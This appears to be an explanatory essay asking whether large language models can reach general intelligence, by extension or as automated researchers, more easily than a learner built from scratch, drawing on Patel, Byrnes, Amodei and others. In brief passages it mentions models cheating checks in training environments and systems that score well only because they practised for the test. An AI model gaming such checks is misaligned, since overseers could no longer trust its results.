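# Can current large language models reach artificial general intelligence more easily than researchers can build it from scratch?

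## What the question compares

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, and learn to do, nearly all the intellectual work people can. Most companies trying to build it start from large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models are far better at some things than at others, and their pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from a person's. Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours during testing, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Formalizing a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step, and this proof is among the hardest in mathematics. Yet when the research organization Epoch AI gave the previous version, Fable 5.1, many examples of Epoch's house style and asked for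 a graphic, the model returned a cluttered graph. A staff designer with the same assignment drew a clean, simple chart, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

A teenager in a first office job could not follow a page of that proof, but after a few weeks would know how the office does things and would not need to be told again. The question is whether researchers would reach AGI more easily by starting from a system that knows so much but picks up new jobs so unevenly, or by building one that learns the way a person does.

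### How a language model learns

An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start at random values. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the network processes an enormous body of text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and at each point gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and does this over trillions of tokens. Grammar and history both help with predicting the next token, so the weights come to hold a great deal of each, even though neither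 is taught explicitly.

Further training gets the model to follow instructions and work through problems. Much of this is now reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check marks each attempt, for example by testing whether a program runs or a sum is correct, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build practice settings for this training, where models rehearse tasks such as using a web browser or making a financial model in Excel. He points out that people don't need a special training phase for every piece of software they might use.

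A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so what a user types doesn't change them. Beyond what the weights already hold, the model can use only the text in its context window, which includes the user's messages, any documents, and the model's own notes and reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a context window of 1 million tokens for Fable 5.2, which is enough for several long novels.

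A new clerk might join an office that has its own filing rules. Contracts go under the client's surname, invoices go under the month of payment, and anything in dispute goes in a red folder until the manager signs it off. The clerk hears the rules on Monday, misfiles two invoices, gets corrected, and needs no reminders by Friday. A month later, the clerk has also noticed that letters from lawyers count as disputes, a rule nobody had stated.

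If someone pastes the three stated rules into an LLM's context window, the model can apply them at once, quite possibly with fewer mistakes than the clerk. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from material in its context window without any change to its weights. The rules are gone when a new session starts, so developers have software save notes and reload them each time. This works well for rules that somebody has written down. The pattern involving lawyers' letters is harder, because someone or something has to notice it before it can go into the notes.

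The clerk's month in the office is an example of continual learning, which means gaining lasting new knowledge and skill from experience after the main training is over. Patel expects it to arrive gradually, as in-context learning did. In-context learning was already striking in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and developers are still improving it.

Sample efficiency is a separate measure of how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The clerk needed one explanation and two corrections. A company could instead retrain an LLM's weights on ten thousand correctly filed documents. The skill would then last, but no office would accept a new employee who needed that many examples. In-context learning can be very quick, but what is learned isn't retained afterward. The clerk learns quickly and retains what was learned, whether about filing, the phone system or the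 manager's temper. A system that learned new skills and concepts about as quickly and broadly as the clerk would be a human-like learner.

### Three definitions of AGI and one model

How close an LLM already is to AGI depends heavily on the definition of AGI. Fable 5.2 is almost there if AGI is defined by performance, fairly close if it is defined by learning, and nowhere near if it is defined by finished jobs.

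*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI by performance, as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, gave the model a range of hard assignments. From a single prompt, it turned a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console with six playable games. When told to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sales reps. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students, but he stopped the experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business. When he asked for a website recreating a very hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was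 a childish game involving bells. The model fixed each problem in minutes but had noticed none of them itself. Mollick concludes that it is "almost" AGI. That conclusion rests on one expert's judgment of a handful of tasks, and he acknowledges that his definition leaves out most actual jobs, because computer work is only part of them.

A stricter performance definition requires the full range of a person's mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the psychology of intelligence testing, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a weight of 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, where the test items resemble the clerk's week. In one, the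 system must format a balance sheet to match a new standard "discussed this week". Another ability on the list is applying a person's rules and corrections consistently over time without being prompted.

GPT-5 is more than a year older than Fable 5.2, so its total score is a poor guide to how the newer model would do. The structure of the score matters more, since a system that stored no new memories but was perfect at everything else would score 90%, and only 100% counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several definitions of AGI, points out that an uneven system therefore cannot pass, however strong it is in some areas. The paper also criticizes the definition for not making clear whether performing well when prompted is enough.

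The ARC Prize, an organization that builds tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, measures AI by its ability to learn. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), treats efficiency as fundamental to measuring intelligence. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, requires the player to explore an unfamiliar interactive environment, plan and work out the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each completed level is scored by dividing a human baseline number of actions by the number the AI took, then squaring the result. An AI that needs 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%. One that needs twice as many as the baseline gets 25%.

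In May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Six months later Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. If it scored the same on every level, it used about nine actions for every eight in the human baseline. This rise makes it hard to maintain that these models cannot cope with a task they have never seen. Still, a model with fixed weights does this learning inside its context window. The test shows that Fable 5.2 can work out an unfamiliar game in one sitting, which is closer to what the clerk learns on a Monday than to what the clerk learns over a month.

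Patel defines AGI as the ability to completely automate, say, 95% of knowledge work jobs. He illustrates his reason for this standard with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that". Patel thinks this reply missed why human workers are valuable, which is that nobody has to build a training program for each such task in each lab, with its own way of preparing slides. In his view, most jobs consist of a hundred small tasks like this, which change from day to day.

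Fable 5.2 falls well short of this standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested it and five other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. In the October round, the two leading models satisfied 65% of the items Epoch would use to judge a person, but Hong and colleagues say every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision. The models did better at well-defined work such as coding, and worse where they had to pick up patterns from examples. One task, making a basic chart, had already been dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

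AI performance on paid freelance work has also risen quickly from a low base. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects, in fields from architecture to audio, that an AI completes at least as well as a paid professional did. The best AI agent managed 2.5% when the index came out, and Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Mowshowitz singles out this index as one where Fable 5.2 made a large further gain. But success on these projects probably overstates how many jobs a model could take over, because a freelance project comes with a brief and ends with a deliverable, while a job includes everything the clerk learned without being told.

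These differences affect the argument about routes. Someone who uses Mollick's definition will think LLMs have nearly reached AGI, while someone who uses Patel's may agree about every test result and still think the hard part has barely begun. The definition at the start of this section requires a system both to do the work and to learn to do it, so it is closer to Patel's.

### Turing's child machine and the three routes

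Before AI was a field, Alan Turing (1950) proposed building a learner first and teaching it afterwards, as a quicker method than writing the whole program by hand. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of roughly a thousand digits a day, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write it, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

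Turing suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program could be short. He expected the education to take about as much work as a human child's. He didn't expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. He compared this process to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy.

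Turing also saw a limit to teaching by reward and punishment. If the teacher has no other way of communicating, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. The same limit applies to a modern model that gets only a pass or a fail at the end of a long task. Turing proposed giving the machine a language in which it could take instructions.

An LLM fits part of this description because it starts out nearly blank and is then educated. But its education is vastly larger than any child's and normally ends before the model is put to use. The three routes to AGI differ largely on whether this makes the LLM a crude child machine that engineers can improve or the wrong kind of machine.

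On the extension route, developers improve LLMs until the models are AGI themselves. They might add better memory, lengthen the context window, train on more kinds of work, or let the weights change during use. The route would succeed if a later version of today's models could be put to work in the office and learn the filing rules, stated and unstated, as the clerk did.

The automated-researcher route requires less learning ability from the LLM and more research ability. The LLM itself might never learn the red-folder filing task. It would instead do the research that finds the missing methods, and the resulting system, which could be quite unlike an LLM, would learn the task. Patel calls the hoped-for researcher, running as a million copies, "automated Ilya", after the AI scientist Ilya Sutskever. He finds it implausible that such a system would discover how to learn well while lacking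 a child's learning abilities. But LLMs already outperform most people at much intellectual work without those abilities, and the same might prove true of research.

The from-scratch route is a modern version of Turing's proposal. Human researchers directly design a different learning system, aiming for a human-like learner from the start.

In practice the routes overlap. Researchers designing a new kind of learner will use LLMs to write their code. Automated researchers might conclude that the best plan is a modest change to the LLM, which would put their work on the extension route. The routes differ in who finds the missing ideas and in whether the system that qualifies as AGI is still a language model.

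### Easier in what sense, and how much from scratch

"Easier" could mean that a route would reach AGI sooner, be more likely to reach it at all, cost less, or need fewer new ideas. A route can be easier in one of these senses and harder in another, as Turing's choice shows. Writing out the adult mind by hand, as he pictured it, needed no new theory of learning but would have taken 3,000 years of labor. The child machine seemed likely to take much less labor, but it depended on a design that nobody had.

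The modern routes can likewise be easier by one measure and harder by another. Extending LLMs might need the fewest new ideas but cost the most money, if each new skill requires its own expensive training. A human-like learner could be cheap to teach once it existed, but no one could predict when it would be discovered. Patel's objection to automated researchers is about likelihood. A person could accept it, put the chance of success at one in five, and still think automated researchers would be the quickest route if they worked.

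Companies are spending enormous sums on LLMs and far less on alternatives, so LLMs could reach AGI sooner simply because more people are working on them. That would settle which route to bet on, but it would not show which is easier for the same effort, which a government or laboratory would want to know when deciding where to put new money.

"From scratch" is also a matter of degree. Turing left open how much to build into the child machine, which could be as simple as possible or start with a complete system of logical inference. Designers today have more existing technology to keep or discard. A new system could drop next-token prediction but keep neural networks, the same chips, the same training software and much of the same text. A more radical design might learn mainly from its own experience, and an even more radical one might not use neural networks at all.

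The from-scratch designs closest to current LLMs are hard to distinguish from extensions of them. An LLM with a new part that rewrites some of its weights every night could be called either one. The most practical dividing line is probably whether the new system starts from the weights of a trained language model, because those weights hold what the model learned in pretraining. A design that starts without them has to acquire its knowledge of the world some other way. It can still use the data centers, engineering experience and collected text from LLM development, so some of the money now going into language models also makes competing designs easier to build.

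## Whether AI researchers that learn poorly could discover how to learn well

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel responds to a defense of current practice that he had heard from people who expect AI to transform the world within five years. He says they concede that training a model on one skill after another is clumsy, but think it worthwhile because it should eventually produce a superhuman AI researcher. A million copies of it could then work out how a machine can learn efficiently from experience.

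Patel finds it very hard to believe that AI systems without a child's learning abilities could discover the algorithm for AGI, when people who had those abilities have failed to find it for the better part of a century. He compares the plan to a business that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume. He also doubts that the companies believe in the plan, since they pay to train models to make slides, a skill an automated AI researcher would not need.

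The joke depends on each sale losing money, because a shop that makes even a penny per sale can do very well on volume. Patel's comparison therefore holds if each copy of an LLM contributes nothing to solving this problem or gets in the way, but it fails if the copies make small contributions that add up.

Patel thinks the problem can be solved, since he expects AGI in the next decade or two, but he disputes the idea that LLMs will discover the solution. He guesses that some company will make the first progress on continual learning, that its rivals will work out the method from using the product, and that reaching the human level will take another five to ten years.

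Patel gave a fuller reason in August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. He imagines a student who has never played the saxophone, tries it for one session and writes notes. Another beginner reads the notes and tries, and so on down the line. Patel argues that no text they could write would let the last student play well on the first try, because at some point the experience has to build up in a brain. An LLM that starts every session with the same weights and a file of notes is in the same position as each new student.

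How much poor learning would hinder an automated researcher depends on how much research resembles playing the saxophone, which is hard to learn from written notes. Much of it doesn't, because scientists already record their results in papers, and a newcomer can use a result without repeating the failures behind it. But scientists learn which experiments are worth running largely by running bad ones, and they are not very good at writing down what they learned.

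Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sutskever agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle. Two people at Anthropic were more hopeful. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said there was some evidence that the problem is easier than it seems, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. If they are right, people may well solve the problem before LLMs are good enough at research to make much difference, so the case for automated researchers matters most if the problem is hard.

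### The reply to Patel

The reply starts from what LLMs already do. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. LLMs outperform people at many intellectual tasks without learning as children do.
2. AI research consists of tasks of that kind.
3. A researcher can find an algorithm without already having it.
4. So LLMs may find the algorithm for human-like learning sooner than people would alone.

The first premise is hard to dispute for a model that can formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Pretraining gives an LLM much of what a person would have to learn along the way, and a system that has read most of a field's papers has less need to learn quickly. But the premise doesn't establish whether a model can do any particular new task despite learning poorly. Patel admits that if he had seen Gemini 3, a 2025 Google model, in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge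 work, which it couldn't. Its impressive performance on many tasks would have misled him about the remaining ones, and such performance could also mislead the people who now expect research to be automated next.

### How much of AI research is new ideas

AI researchers spend much of their time writing code, launching training runs, diagnosing crashes and reading what other people have tried. LLMs can plainly do a lot of this. *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self improvement*, a blog post about AI that speeds up its own development, calls it "unassailably true" that AI can write short programs and "almost certainly true" that AI will speed up AI research if the first steps of its argument hold. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) writes that he now believes AI will take over AI research from end to end, a view he calls reluctant because the implications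 are so large.

However, improving a known kind of system may be different work from conceiving a new one. Judea Pearl, for example, proposed belief propagation in 1982 as a general way of reasoning under uncertainty. The method works out probabilities in a network of connected facts by having each point repeatedly update its neighbors. It needed no powerful computer, and a person could work through a small case by hand. Faster coding and cheaper experiments would probably not have led to it much sooner, because the idea itself was missing.

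Robert Gallager had already published essentially the same method in 1962, as a way of correcting errors in transmitted messages, but researchers did not recognize the two as the same until 1996. A system that could read every paper in every field and check whether any of them helped with the problem at hand might have saved Pearl's field twenty years, even if it could not learn like a child. It would, though, have had to recognize that a method described in a paper about noisy telephone lines applied to probability problems in general, which Gallager himself had not pointed out.

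AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, also drew on existing ideas. Programmers had already used self-play, tree search and the same type of neural network in game-playing programs. DeepMind's achievement was to combine them and discover how well they worked together. If the missing learning algorithm is a similar combination, LLMs have a real chance of finding it, since they can draw on all the component ideas and try many combinations.

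A commenter addressed as Alex argues that AI research now needs very few new concepts, in the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a 2026 post by Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI. Alex says that statistics, deep learning, reinforcement learning and the engineering of fast software all have well-developed ideas, and that many improvements remain that would require little new understanding. LLMs also need to learn little on the job, Alex says, because they have learned so much beforehand. But Alex concedes that today's models are bad at continual learning, and that developers might have to give them better learning algorithms before they can automate AI research. In that case, people would have to make at least part of the discovery themselves.

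Byrnes thinks LLMs are excellent at using concepts from their pretraining data and poor at inventing and using new ones. In his view, the data are so vast that a model can do a lot without needing new concepts. He and Alex could both be right about ordinary AI research and still disagree about whether existing ideas are enough to achieve human-like learning.

Some of what an LLM already knows would probably still apply if AGI required a different method. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares AI methods to species on an evolutionary tree, where AGI and LLMs could share a recent or a distant ancestor. Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning, the method of training networks with many layers. The two might diverge only at the transformer, the 2017 design on which LLMs depend.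 The later they diverge, the more of an LLM's knowledge would still apply. If they diverge earlier, or if AGI depends on some part of brain science that nobody has worked out, an LLM would have much less of an advantage over human researchers.

### Finding an algorithm without having it

The third premise is true in general, because having an ability is different from understanding how it works. The people who programmed AlphaGo could not play Go nearly as well as it did. Children can learn without being able to explain how they do it, and scientists have found the learning algorithm no easier to identify, even though their own brains run it.

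This answers a harsher version of Patel's objection, that it is circular to expect an AI that falls short of AGI to invent AGI. The objection would hold if inventing AGI required every ability that AGI includes, but a specialist in designing algorithms could be enough. The definition of AGI covers nearly all intellectual work, so a first-rate designer of algorithms could fail to qualify because it never learns an office's filing rules.

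Patel's own objection, that the research may require learning on the job, is harder to dismiss. A researcher six months into a hard problem is usually better at it than on the first day. If finding a new learning algorithm takes years of this kind of improvement, then an LLM needs the ability to learn this way to do the search, and it lacks that ability.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks an AI will become excellent at AI research through a kind of competence that carries over to every other field. If so, no AI could be a brilliant researcher and a poor learner. By the time automated researchers were good enough to find the algorithm for learning well, somebody would already have found it, so the circularity objection would hold in practice. LLMs weaken this argument somewhat, since their mix of abilities already differs from people's in many ways, and the same model can be superb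 at mathematics and clumsy with charts. But research on learning could still require being a good learner.

Self-improvement may also require a minimum level of intelligence. According to an older passage quoted in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, nobody can avoid the problem of general intelligence by building a "seed AI", a system designed to improve itself, and "bootstrapping from an unintelligent core". Self-improvement becomes useful only once the system has some intelligence to apply. Interconnects thinks it reasonable to believe that today's models are general and useful enough to have reached the start of that stage. If there is such a threshold, the question is how much intelligence is enough, which is easier to investigate than whether it is a contradiction for poor learners to discover how to learn well.

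Byrnes expects LLMs to help whoever finds the next kind of AI, but only in the way that existing tools like Google and PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, do. To explain how a simple core of intelligence could have escaped everyone for so long, he pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Nobody had proved it when he wrote in 2025, despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that hard problems can stay unsolved for a long time even if the answer turns out to be elegant.

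Finding an algorithm for human-like learning differs from proving the Riemann hypothesis in a way that matters for LLMs. Mathematicians know precisely what a proof of the hypothesis has to establish, and a computer can check each step of a formal proof. But nobody has written down what the learning algorithm must satisfy, and the only sure way to check a candidate is to let it learn for a while and see how well it does.

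### What evolution proves

Evolution is the clearest example of a process that produced human-like learning without being able to learn that way itself. It cannot think, remember or plan. Organisms reproduce with small variations, and those that survive and reproduce pass their variations on. Over hundreds of millions of years, this produced nervous systems, then brains, and eventually humans. A search process therefore does not have to learn well, or at all, to discover a system that does. This refutes the claim that the automated-researcher route is impossible in principle.

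Evolution's example doesn't show how quickly poor learners could discover how to learn well. Evolution tested an enormous number of animals, each of which had to live for some time before its trial gave a result. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that the computation in a human lifetime is roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. By the same estimate, that much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost around $30,000 five years later. At the lower price, a thousand lifetime-length trials of candidate learners would cost $30 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. A billion trials would cost $30 trillion, even though a billion lifetimes is fewer than the number of people now alive.

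So blind search is infeasible, and automated researchers would have to choose their trials far better than evolution did. They almost certainly could, since an LLM can do some of the diagnosis that Turing expected of his experimenter. It can also run small trials at a tiny fraction of the cost of full-scale ones, but the results may be misleading, because a trick that works in a small network often does nothing for a large one.

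Another commenter makes a more encouraging argument from evolution. Evolution searches only locally, keeping changes that help immediately, so the brain's learning algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared, unless it is so simple that evolution found it in about one step. Researchers who followed a similar path would be able to see their progress along the way. This would suit LLMs very well, since they do best when they get feedback on whether an attempt has worked.

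But researchers may not be able to follow the same path. A third commenter compares them to someone copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. Engineers developed the engine through a series of cruder machines that each worked, but the copy may do nothing until the last piece is in place, depending on the order in which the parts are made. The commenter who raised the argument from local search also allows that a single innovation might account for most of the value. Byrnes expects something close to this, with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work between a brain-like system that looks unimpressive and one that surpasses people in nearly everything. In that case, automated researchers would have little evidence for most of the search that they were on the right track, and promising ideas would keep losing to small improvements in LLMs.

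Evolution also had a test of learning that animals could not cheat, because those that learned badly tended to die. Automated researchers will work toward whatever score their developers choose. Measuring how well a system learns a job over a month, including its unspoken rules, would be slow and hard to get right. An easier test might reward systems that had only practiced for it.

### Automated research that stops short of AGI

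LLMs could also take over a large part of AI research without reaching the part that Patel cares about. Improving an LLM gives clear feedback, because researchers can measure whether a change lowers the penalty for wrong predictions or raises a benchmark score. A company could run vast numbers of unreliable agents on such problems and keep the few attempts that scored well. This might push LLMs to the limit of what their design allows much faster than people could, without requiring a new idea about learning.

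If that limit lies below AGI, the resulting machine might do familiar work that would take a person centuries, yet fail at simple tasks outside its training. It might also be unable to come up with anything new, in which case it could not discover a system to replace it.

This is one of four possibilities:

- LLMs are already on a continuous path to AGI, and automated researchers only have to keep going.
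- LLMs lack something essential, but further improvement supplies it, probably in a sudden jump.
- LLMs never acquire what they lack, yet they automate their own improvement and end up as the odd machine.
- LLMs cannot automate even their own improvement, and people remain the bottleneck, with LLMs to help them with proofs, literature searches and code.

A rising share of AI research done by AI is evidence against the last possibility, but it does little to distinguish the other three, because the odd machine and the future AGI would both keep getting better at improving LLMs until one of them stopped. Better evidence would come from research in which the agents had no benchmark score to improve, or from an LLM that proposed a new learning method that people had not considered and that worked.

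Commercial incentives make it somewhat more likely that companies will build AI researchers that learn poorly. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the leading companies won't risk pursuing a new kind of AI while scaling up LLMs continues to pay off. They would presumably have their automated researchers work on scaling LLMs too. If progress stalled, Alexander expects the companies to spend a few confused months trying existing alternatives. At that point, even an AI researcher that couldn't come up with new ideas could be extremely useful for testing existing ones.

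### A worked comparison of the routes

Even if automated researchers could find the algorithm for learning well, building them might take so long that people would find it sooner on their own.

Suppose people working without LLMs would need D years to find the algorithm. Building useful automated researchers takes B years. During those years, direct work on the algorithm continues at a fraction f of its normal pace, because money and talent have gone elsewhere. Once the automated researchers are ready, the search runs s times as fast as people alone would manage. By then, direct work has covered fB years' worth of the distance, which leaves D − fB years' worth to go. The total time is

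B + (D − fB)/s

The following numbers are invented and only illustrate how the quantities affect one another. Let D be 20 years, B be 5 years and f be one half. After five years, people have done 2.5 years' worth of work and 17.5 remain. If the automated researchers don't help, s is 1 and the total is 22.5 years, so building them has added 2.5 years. If they speed up the search by a fifth, the total is 19.6 years. If they triple its speed, the total is 10.8 years. The table also includes the cases where direct work stops entirely and where it continues at full pace.

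| Speed-up of the search (s) | Direct work stops (f = 0) | Half pace (f = 0.5) | Full pace (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 years | 22.5 years | 20.0 years |
| 1.2 | 21.7 years | 19.6 years | 17.5 years |
| 3 | 11.7 years | 10.8 years | 10.0 years |

The detour saves time if s exceeds (D − fB)/(D − B), provided B is shorter than D. With half-pace work, this threshold is 17.5/15, or about 1.17. Exceeding it does not require a million copies of Sutskever, and a tool of the kind Byrnes expects might be enough. Even if he is right that a person will find the next kind of AI, LLMs could still make that happen several years sooner.

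The harder the problem is, the smaller the speed-up needed to justify the detour. If people were only six years from the answer, the same detour would leave 3.5 years' worth of work to do in a single year, so s would have to exceed 3.5. If they were a hundred years away, a speed-up of 3% would be enough. As Patel points out, people have struggled for most of a century. That makes LLMs seem less likely to succeed, but it also means that a small amount of help would be worth waiting for.

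How much direct work will continue is also uncertain. Alexander's account of commercial caution suggests a low f at the big companies, but Byrnes thinks the work that matters is done by researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results openly. They don't need giant data centers, so the boom in LLMs may slow them less than the spending figures suggest. Companies will also keep building LLMs for the revenue, so most of the B years will pass whether or not anyone chooses this route.

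The same arithmetic can include Patel's skepticism. Suppose automated researchers have some chance of tripling the speed of the search and otherwise have no effect on it. With half-pace work, the average total falls below 20 years once that chance exceeds about 21%. The plan could therefore be a reasonable bet even for someone who thinks it will probably fail, but not for someone who puts the chance at 5%.

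Whether the detour saves time depends on s, the speed-up in finding a learning algorithm. We can't infer s from a speed-up in coding alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how chatbots that supplied short snippets of code gave way to agents that write and edit whole files. Suppose such agents make coding ten times as fast and change nothing else. If coding takes up 40% of the search, the remaining work shrinks to 64% of its former length, s is about 1.6, and the total in the half-pace example is 16.2 years. If the search is mostly a matter of having the right idea, and coding takes up only 10% of it, s is about 1.1 and the total is 20.9 years, slightly longer than without the detour.

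## The case for turning language models themselves into AGI

Supporters of extending LLMs doubt that anyone needs to invent a better learner, so their case doesn't depend on whether LLMs could invent one. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is the most confident of them. In an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), he said the company had settled the debate about how far text models can go, saying "it is going to go to AGI". OpenAI had just shut down video generation because the video models belonged to a different branch of the technology and the company didn't have enough computing power for both. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models, Brockman replied "absolutely, yes", and said that a company has to choose a path and bet on it.

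Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, does not expect LLMs ever to learn as people do. He thinks this matters little, and compares the industry to airplane makers who have stopped trying to build a bird and are turning the Wright brothers' airplane into a 737. He was answering a June 2025 essay in which Patel complained that LLMs were mediocre at picking clips from his transcripts and didn't improve with feedback the way a human editor would. Lambert replied that nobody gives the model what the editor has seen. He calls continual learning a "systems problem", and predicts that LLMs with enough context and computing power will look indistinguishable from continual learners. Everything published on Interconnects would come to about 500,000 tokens, which an existing model could read at once, though he had never tried it. He expected better tools for gathering such material in 2026, and something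 that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027.

Epoch's house-style test is awkward for this view, because Fable 5.1 failed it even with many examples in front of it.

Amodei is more guarded than either of them. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that existing training methods and in-context learning "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. He gave this a 90% chance within ten years and roughly a 50% chance within one to three. He also thought developers had a good chance of solving continual learning in a year or two, but that most of the economic value did not depend on it. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) reported that by September he was still describing progress as exponential and now called it a warning sign that the industry needed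 to slow down.

All three men have a stake in LLMs, but so does Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and disagrees with them. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade, though not through models built exactly like today's. He thought AGI might take one or two more breakthroughs, and the gaps he listed included learning from a few examples and learning continuously.

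### How the steps are supposed to add up to a worker

Pretraining teaches a model what people have written about offices, including what an invoice is and how a dispute usually starts. It takes on the order of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a leading model in 2025, and it leaves out whatever people seldom write down. For example, Brockman said that OpenAI's models had the best results in programming competitions but had never been exposed to the messy code that real companies keep, and that OpenAI fell behind Anthropic in making a useful coding assistant.

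OpenAI addressed this problem with reinforcement learning. From about mid-2025, a team built practice environments in which the model did real software engineering and had to handle odd interruptions. The model already knew about programming, and this training brought it closer to being able to do the job.

Practice of this kind teaches the model little for the computing it uses, because the model has to produce a whole attempt, perhaps hours of work, before it gets any feedback on whether the attempt succeeded. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), estimates that it yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computing as next-token prediction, which is a modern version of Turing's complaint about rewards and punishments. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI assumes that it runs them at 5% to 20% of their peak speed, compared with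 15% to 35% for pretraining. And someone has to build each environment and write a check that the model can't cheat.

The case for this method is weaker when a computer can't check the work. Amodei's remaining doubt, even over ten years, is about tasks like planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He is almost certain that models will manage these too, because he already sees skills carrying over from work that a computer can check to work that it can't.

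A model with this training is well prepared for office work in general, but it still has to learn the habits of a particular office. Supporters of extending language models into AGI propose three substitutes for the month on the job in which a new clerk would learn them.

One is a longer context window. Amodei told Patel that a million tokens can hold days of human learning and that extending the window further is only an engineering problem. The difficulty is memory, because the system must store results for every token in the window while the model works. If a million tokens covered one week of the clerk's experience, six months would take 26 million. Patel objected that windows had barely grown for about two years and that people find models get worse at using very long ones. Amodei said this decline can happen when developers train a model on shorter texts than they later let it read.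 People also disagree about whether any amount of reading can replace a change to the weights.

Notes are much cheaper, but they lose information. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes improving code with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. After the agent condensed the session into a summary, it often undid such improvements because the summary left out the reasons for them. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, suggests writing the reason in a code comment, as programmers do. That should help when someone can tell in advance which reasons will matter, but nobody could have done so with the lawyers' letters.

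The third substitute is periodic retraining. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, imagines developers training a model further every week, and eventually every day, on more and more data from real work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a reply to Patel that this could resemble human learning quite closely, because people also notice what went well or badly and adjust. He granted that current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each case, but he regards both as differences of degree.

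The difference of degree is large for the clerk's office, because two misfiled invoices are very little data for retraining a model. A developer could pool corrections from a thousand offices, but their rules differ, so the model would get better at filing in general and might still put the disputed invoice in the wrong folder.

### Patel's dilemma

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel infers from AI companies' spending on practice environments that they expect models to go on learning poorly. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in training them beforehand to use Excel or a web browser, and that if they won't, AGI is not close.

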